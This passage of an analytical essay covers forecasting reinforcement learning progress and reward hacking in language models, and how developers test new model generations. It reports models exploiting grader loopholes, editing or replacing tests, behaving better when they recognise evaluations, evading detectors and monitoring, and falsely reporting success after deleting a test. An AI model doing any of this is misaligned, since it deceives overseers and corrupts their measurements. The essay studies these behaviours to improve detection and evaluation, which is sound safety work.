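This is a good forecast, but it extrapolates much less far than forecasts of pretraining loss do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss partly from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. Khatri and colleagues forecast the rest of a run from its beginning, extrapolating to two or nearly three times the compute. Their formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so its constants have to be fitted again for a new model.

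Changes to the training recipe can also move the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final pass rate, so a developer who compared the two limits after a short run would have picked the worse one.

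*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes a step towards a formula that covers several models. It finds that, among base models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with a lower pretraining loss performed better afterwards. The correlation between loss and performance ranged from −0.93 to −0.99 and was strongest with the most reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the large gap between GPT-4o and o1, which had the same pretraining loss but very different amounts of reinforcement learning. The finding suggests that a forecaster who knows both the loss and the amount of reinforcement learning could predict performance much better than one who knows only the loss, at least for a fixed recipe.

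### How far do the curves extend?

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such curves on tasks that differed from the training problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for programming and planning.

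The S-shaped curve and a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on 48,000 mathematics problems followed the simpler curve more closely, while the model trained on those plus about 5,000 programming problems levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve.

The constants from the earlier example show why a short test can't distinguish a straight line from an S-shaped curve. The line here matches the curve's height and slope at 10,000 GPU-hours.

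| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 20,000 | 0.567 | 0.569 |
| 100,000 | 0.664 | 0.730 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.696 | 0.961 |

After a doubling, the forecasts differ by 0.002, far less than the roughly 0.02 error Khatri and colleagues found in their estimates of the ceiling. After a hundredfold increase, one curve predicts that the model will fail 30% of the problems, and the other predicts 4%.

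Cheng and colleagues also found that the same mathematics training shifted the scores of Qwen models and Google's open Gemma models in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. For those tests, a curve fitted to one family may not even predict whether another family's scores will rise or fall.

Much longer forecasts are possible in video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small agents from scratch in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and forecast the results of using 10 and 100 times as much compute. The raw game score was hard to predict, so they converted it to an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. Two agents play the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, so the stronger agent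 should win about 78% of the levels. The forecast win rates were off by about 6 percentage points at 10 times the compute and 11 at 100 times.

In Craftax, the overall trend hid a reversal in which a larger agent was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which earns more reward, and gave up the first skill as they learned the second. The smaller agent had the advantage during the switch because it could play more of the game with the same compute. The researchers doubt that one law can cover every reinforcement learning environment.

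Elo ratings also have a drawback for safety work. They only show that an agent beats the others, so an agent that gets high scores by exploiting a bug can be rated as highly as one that does the task as intended.

### Ord's exchange rate

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated how much reinforcement learning a developer needs to match the effect of longer reasoning. The estimate, from November 2025, relies mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. On AIME, the mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. On a logarithmic scale, the second line is twice as steep, so

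equivalent increase in answering compute = √(increase in reinforcement learning compute)

By this rule, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as 100 times the compute at answer time, and 10 times as much helps about as much as 3 times the compute. The comparison of o1 with o3 fits the rule, since o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning and could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

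Developers could still scale up reinforcement learning at first without adding much to total training compute, because they used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected only one or two more tenfold increases that would add little to the total.

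This rule is rough because it comes mostly from one developer's results on one kind of competition, and the original charts didn't show absolute amounts of compute. Ord expects the straight lines to be the middle parts of S-shaped curves, and a better training recipe could change the rate, so the rule is a poor basis for predicting when progress will stop.

### Scores that include cheating

The newer curves predict the grader's scores, and a grader that accepts a hacked answer counts it as a success. This was probably a minor problem for Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs, because a program compared each final answer with the known one, which left the model little to tamper with. It is a much bigger problem for programming.

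*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems using a test program with three loopholes. They also checked the solutions with a complete set of tests that did not affect training. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests reached 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. A forecaster who saw only the flawed test results could have predicted the 86% exactly and thought the model was still improving.

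The hacking rate itself gave a late warning, since it stayed above 25% only from about step 164. The researchers got an earlier signal by giving the model completed solutions that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem, then asking whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The share of solutions for which the model answered all of these questions correctly rose about 40 steps before hacking took off. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did worst on the questions hacked 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those that did best hacked 37%.

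A low hacking rate also may not show what a model has already learned. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they switched back, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas reaching that rate the first time took 164. Any curve based only on the current hacking rate would give the same prediction for this model as for one that had never hacked.

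### Forecasting which exploits will appear

In 2026, EleutherAI tried to forecast which exploits a model would learn, when those exploits were still rare. It used programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, each with a hint in the problem description. To save time and get steadier results, it trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, and tested it on kinds of exploit not in those examples.

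For the importance sampling described earlier, EleutherAI modified a copy of the model to exploit loopholes often, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. It then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write that opening. For example, if 5% of the continuations contain an exploit, and the original model is a million times less likely than the copy to write the opening, the estimated rate is 0.05 / 1,000,000, or one in 20 million.

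Early in training, these estimates were far too low.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last is impossible, which shows how noisy the method is. The early errors arose because the method used openings that planned an exploit, while the model was apparently finding most exploits by accident. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "cheat", compared with only 16.7% by checkpoint 44.

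The direction of the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the trend over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploits would later appear in more than 10% of answers. The trend ranked all six cases that did above all ten that didn't. But eight of the ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly measured whether the method could tell the models apart. EleutherAI thought the task was probably too easy. Forecasting which exploits will appear within one reinforcement learning run would be much harder.

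### Forecasting when hacking will take over

Deng and colleagues have come closest to a scaling law for reward hacking. For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each step, it samples a set of answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities by a rule fitted to real training runs. Under this rule, a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the others.

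They fitted the rule to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used the simulator to forecast when hacks would make up half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, under eight training recipes that were not used in the fitting. The typical error was 11.3%, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85. Forecasts based on five real runs of the larger model per recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because real runs vary so much by chance.

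This forecast of reward hacking in a larger model from a smaller one succeeded even with some changes to the training, which shows that hacking isn't inherently unpredictable. However, both models belong to the Qwen3 family and trained on the same pool of problems, and the simulator needs sample answers from the larger model before that model starts training. The researchers also knew about both loopholes and could detect their use. The training changes, such as a different order of problems or number of answers per problem, were small compared with the move from chat training to agents.

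### What data would a law for reward hacking need?

A more general law would have to predict hacking across model families, tasks and kinds of loophole. Fitting one would first require recording both the grade each answer received and whether it truly succeeded, as Khalifa and colleagues did in their puzzle experiments. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* builds loopholes into its tasks so that a program can count every use of them. Developers' own training tasks are messier, and counts of hacking in them leave out any hacks that the detectors miss.

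The data would also need to cover several model families. In an earlier study, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen, the larger model, did so in less than 5%. Yet the much smaller Qwen3-4B quickly learned to hack in the loophole experiment, where the prompt named a function the model could replace. A fit would therefore need to describe the environment as well as include a constant for each family.

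Studies need to vary model size and reward quality separately, because each can change the effect of the other. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less on questions about images. But the 32-billion-parameter model still scored 54.9% on the paper's measure of hacking when trained with a poor reward, and 11.9% with a better one. A study that used only one of these rewards would give a misleading estimate of how much increasing model size reduces hacking.

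Task size and difficulty also affect hacking, though not always in the same direction. *SpecBench* found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew predictably with the number of lines of code a task required. The models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests revealed the gap. Harder tasks usually led to more hacking in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, but Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B cheated in only 14% of its passing solutions on a harder set of programming problems, compared with 38% on the easier one. They think it cheated less because the hacks were also harder to carry out. A law for predicting hacking would probably need separate measures of how hard a task is to solve and how hard it is to hack.

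Finally, researchers would have to repeat each run, because chance has a large effect on when hacking starts. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took only about 9,000 GPU-hours, about 28 per run, because the models were tiny. Ten repeats of Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take a million GPU-hours on newer chips. So researchers would have to fit a law to many small runs and test it on a few large ones.

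Even a large collection of runs would mostly cover known loopholes. Researchers could leave some kinds of loophole out of the fit and check whether the law predicts how often models exploit them. But Deng and colleagues' simulator has to start from the rate at which the untrained model hacks each problem, and a developer can't measure that rate for a loophole it hasn't noticed.

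## How can a developer test a new generation when old trends may not hold?

Trends from older models are still useful for the parts of training that stay the same, but a developer needs new evidence for the parts that change. The developer can gather some of this evidence before training starts and some during training, but can test the complete result only at the end.

In an invented example, a developer has so far used reinforcement learning only on mathematics and short programming problems. Its models, large and small, cheated on about 1% of the programming problems. For its next generation, it adds long tasks in which the model works on a software project for hundreds of steps with a command line, and it keeps the rest of the training recipe the same. The developer wants to know whether the new model will also cheat about 1% of the time.

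### What will change?

The developer should list everything that will differ from the last generation, because changing the training method brings several other changes with it. It should then check whether its earlier models differed from each other in the same ways.

| Part of the training | Next generation | Did earlier models differ in this? | Value of old trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Same method | Yes, in size | Good for loss, fair for capability |
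| Task length | Up to hundreds of steps | No | None |
| Access to files and commands | New | No | None |
| Grader | Tests a whole project instead of one answer | No | None |
| Share of training spent on mathematics | Smaller | Slightly | Fair for test scores |

The 1% rate comes from models that had no project files to tamper with, so it doesn't predict the rate on the long tasks. It may not hold for the short problems either, because models that learn to cheat on one kind of task can start cheating on others, as happened in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

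Making this list costs almost nothing, but it only shows where the developer lacks evidence.

### Trying the new tasks on other models

The developer can fill part of the gap by training small models on the new tasks. *Steering RL Training* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with a loophole, and each run took about three hours on four chips. Ten such runs would take 120 chip-hours, about 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Long tasks take more compute per attempt, but runs with small models should still need relatively little.

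In the example, the developer trains one copy of a small model on the old tasks and another on the old and new tasks together, and repeats each run several times. It then tests both copies on the long tasks. The first cheats on 2% of them and the second on 20%, mostly by editing the test files. Both had the same tools in the test, so the difference comes from training on the new tasks.

A result like this is strong evidence of a loophole. Finding no loophole would be much weaker evidence that the tasks are sound, because a small model may lack the skill to find one. The developer should therefore give the new tasks to its last finished model, which is far more capable, and ask it to look for loopholes. This needs no extra training, though the model can still miss loopholes that a long training run would expose.

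Thaman offers a test for small models that takes fewer resources to run and consists of simple tasks joined into chains. In chains of five tasks, models used exploits 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 8.1% in equally long chains of the full tasks. Exploits became more common in both versions as the chains got longer, so the simpler version can reveal this pattern, but it understates the rate.

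### Repairing the graders

Many loopholes come from ordinary carelessness when developers set up a task. In the standard set-up, Thaman followed common practice and stored grading scripts and other files about the task where the agent could read them. Thaman then moved or protected those files, randomised intermediate results, verified each step and made the grader reject malformed submissions.

These repairs cut the average exploit rate across 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The models still solved about as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before). No single repair reduced exploits as much. Stricter checks and protected grading files reduced them by 41.5% when used alone, and limiting which files the agent could read reduced them by 36.9%.

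That is a large improvement for fairly simple engineering, but the repairs only removed opportunities to cheat. They didn't change the models or what a model does when it finds a loophole. A developer should therefore repair every known loophole in the training tasks, so that training can't reinforce its use, but leave some in the tests it runs afterwards. Otherwise it can't tell an honest model from one that had no chance to cheat. Thaman also expects repairs to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

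The method for detecting exploits needs checking too. A manual check found three false alarms among 50 runs that Thaman's rules had flagged, and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could contain missed exploits, which would make the true average exploit rate almost twice the measured 6.5%.

In the example, the developer makes the test files read-only and retrains the small model. The model's cheating rate on the long tasks falls from 20% to 3%.

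### Harder and longer tasks

Thaman's harder versions of the tasks kept the same loopholes but added more data, misleading extra files, tighter limits and further hidden checks.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 |
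| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.2 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.8 |

All 13 models hacked more on the harder tasks. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose more than sixfold and R1-Zero's only 1.6-fold, but R1-Zero's rose by more percentage points. A developer therefore has to measure the rates on both easy and hard tasks, because it can't calculate the hard-task rate by adding a fixed amount to the easy-task rate or multiplying it by a fixed factor.

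Exploits also become more common as tasks get longer, but the increase isn't steady. In chains of linked steps, Thaman found few exploits with one or two steps, moderately more with three or four, and a sharp rise at five, after which the rate levelled off. A developer that tested only chains of up to four steps would have missed the jump. Thaman suggests that it occurs because agents can check their own work in the first four steps, while the grader judges the fifth on data they can't see. If so, the jump comes from the lack of feedback and could occur at a different length in other tasks. The developer in the example should vary task length separately from how easily the model can check its work.

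### During training

Once the main run starts, the developer can test saved copies of the model at intervals, and the early results may give some warning of which exploits will spread. The developer can also intervene when it detects a hack. *Steering RL Training* compared subtracting points from the answer with leaving the answer out of the update.

With a perfect detector, penalizing hacks kept the hacking rate at about 0%, while leaving them out of training let it rise to 0.9%. The model still replaced the testing function in some correct solutions, which the detector didn't flag, so training could keep reinforcing that behavior. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs with penalties, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

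Once a developer uses a detector's results to change the training, its later results are harder to interpret. Suppose the share of flagged answers falls from 5% to 0.1%. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the detector misses. *Steering RL Training* reports cases in which models exploited flaws in the detectors. The developer therefore needs a second check, such as a set of hidden tests, whose results never affect the training.

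### Testing the finished model

The finished model needs new tests even if all earlier results were good, because only these tests measure the combined effect of the full-size base model and all its training. During these tests, the model should have the tools, permissions, instructions and token budget that customers will give it, since tests with a smaller budget can miss some exploits.

In the example, the new model cheats on 3 of 300 standard long tasks (1%) and 12 of 300 harder ones (4%). The 1% rate matches the old rate, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 0.2% to 3%. The old trend did not predict the 4% rate on harder tasks.

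The main obstacle is that models increasingly recognise tests. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a test with a planted opportunity to misbehave.

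AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK government test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

A model may consider that it could be in a test without acting differently. As cheema explains, Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model counts only transcripts in which evidence from inside the model linked this awareness to a particular choice. The figure was 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

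Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, cheated about 10% of the time on peralice's set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws, and peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, much of the improvement applies only to obvious traps.

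OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose incorrectly.

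A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by raising every measured rate by a standard amount. Even experts with detailed access can disagree about its effect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation.

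Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to recreate an AISI cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

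### Tests closer to real use

More realistic tests can reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* automatically builds honeypots (opportunities to misbehave) into real software projects. It used four of them to test several leading models. Recognising the test usually made the models less likely to misbehave, but some still did. The researchers had given the models conflicting goals, so the results don't show how often models misbehave without such prompting.

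A developer can study records of real use, which avoids artificial settings. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overstating success and severe attempts to evade monitoring each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set. Such records are better evidence about ordinary work than any honeypot, but they are available only after people have started relying on the model, and they reveal only the misbehaviour that reviewers can find.

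In the example, the developer could first let its own staff use the new model on real projects under close monitoring, then release it to a few customers. If the staff trial goes badly, the developer can hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why a finding of low risk doesn't carry over

Developers and outside reviewers combine such evidence to judge the overall risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It based this partly on the models' limited ability to act covertly and on experience with earlier Claude models.

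Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief, and the risk report was their only source.

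A simple calculation shows why the reason for the conclusion matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and a misaligned model of its ability would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is

0.10 × 0.001 = 0.01%

Suppose the next generation is equally likely to be misaligned, but is capable enough to raise the second figure to 5%. The risk is now

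0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

In this example, the risk has risen fiftyfold, although the model is no more likely to be misaligned and may score the same on alignment tests. The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

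Anthropic has already raised its own rating once, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from research automation, another of the risks in the report, was low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

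Experience with an older model doesn't fully carry over to a new one either, and a new model has no record of public use on the day of its release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The developer in the example might reasonably release its model with monitoring. If it doubled the length of the training tasks for the next generation, it would need to test again, but it would have one earlier model trained on long tasks to compare with.
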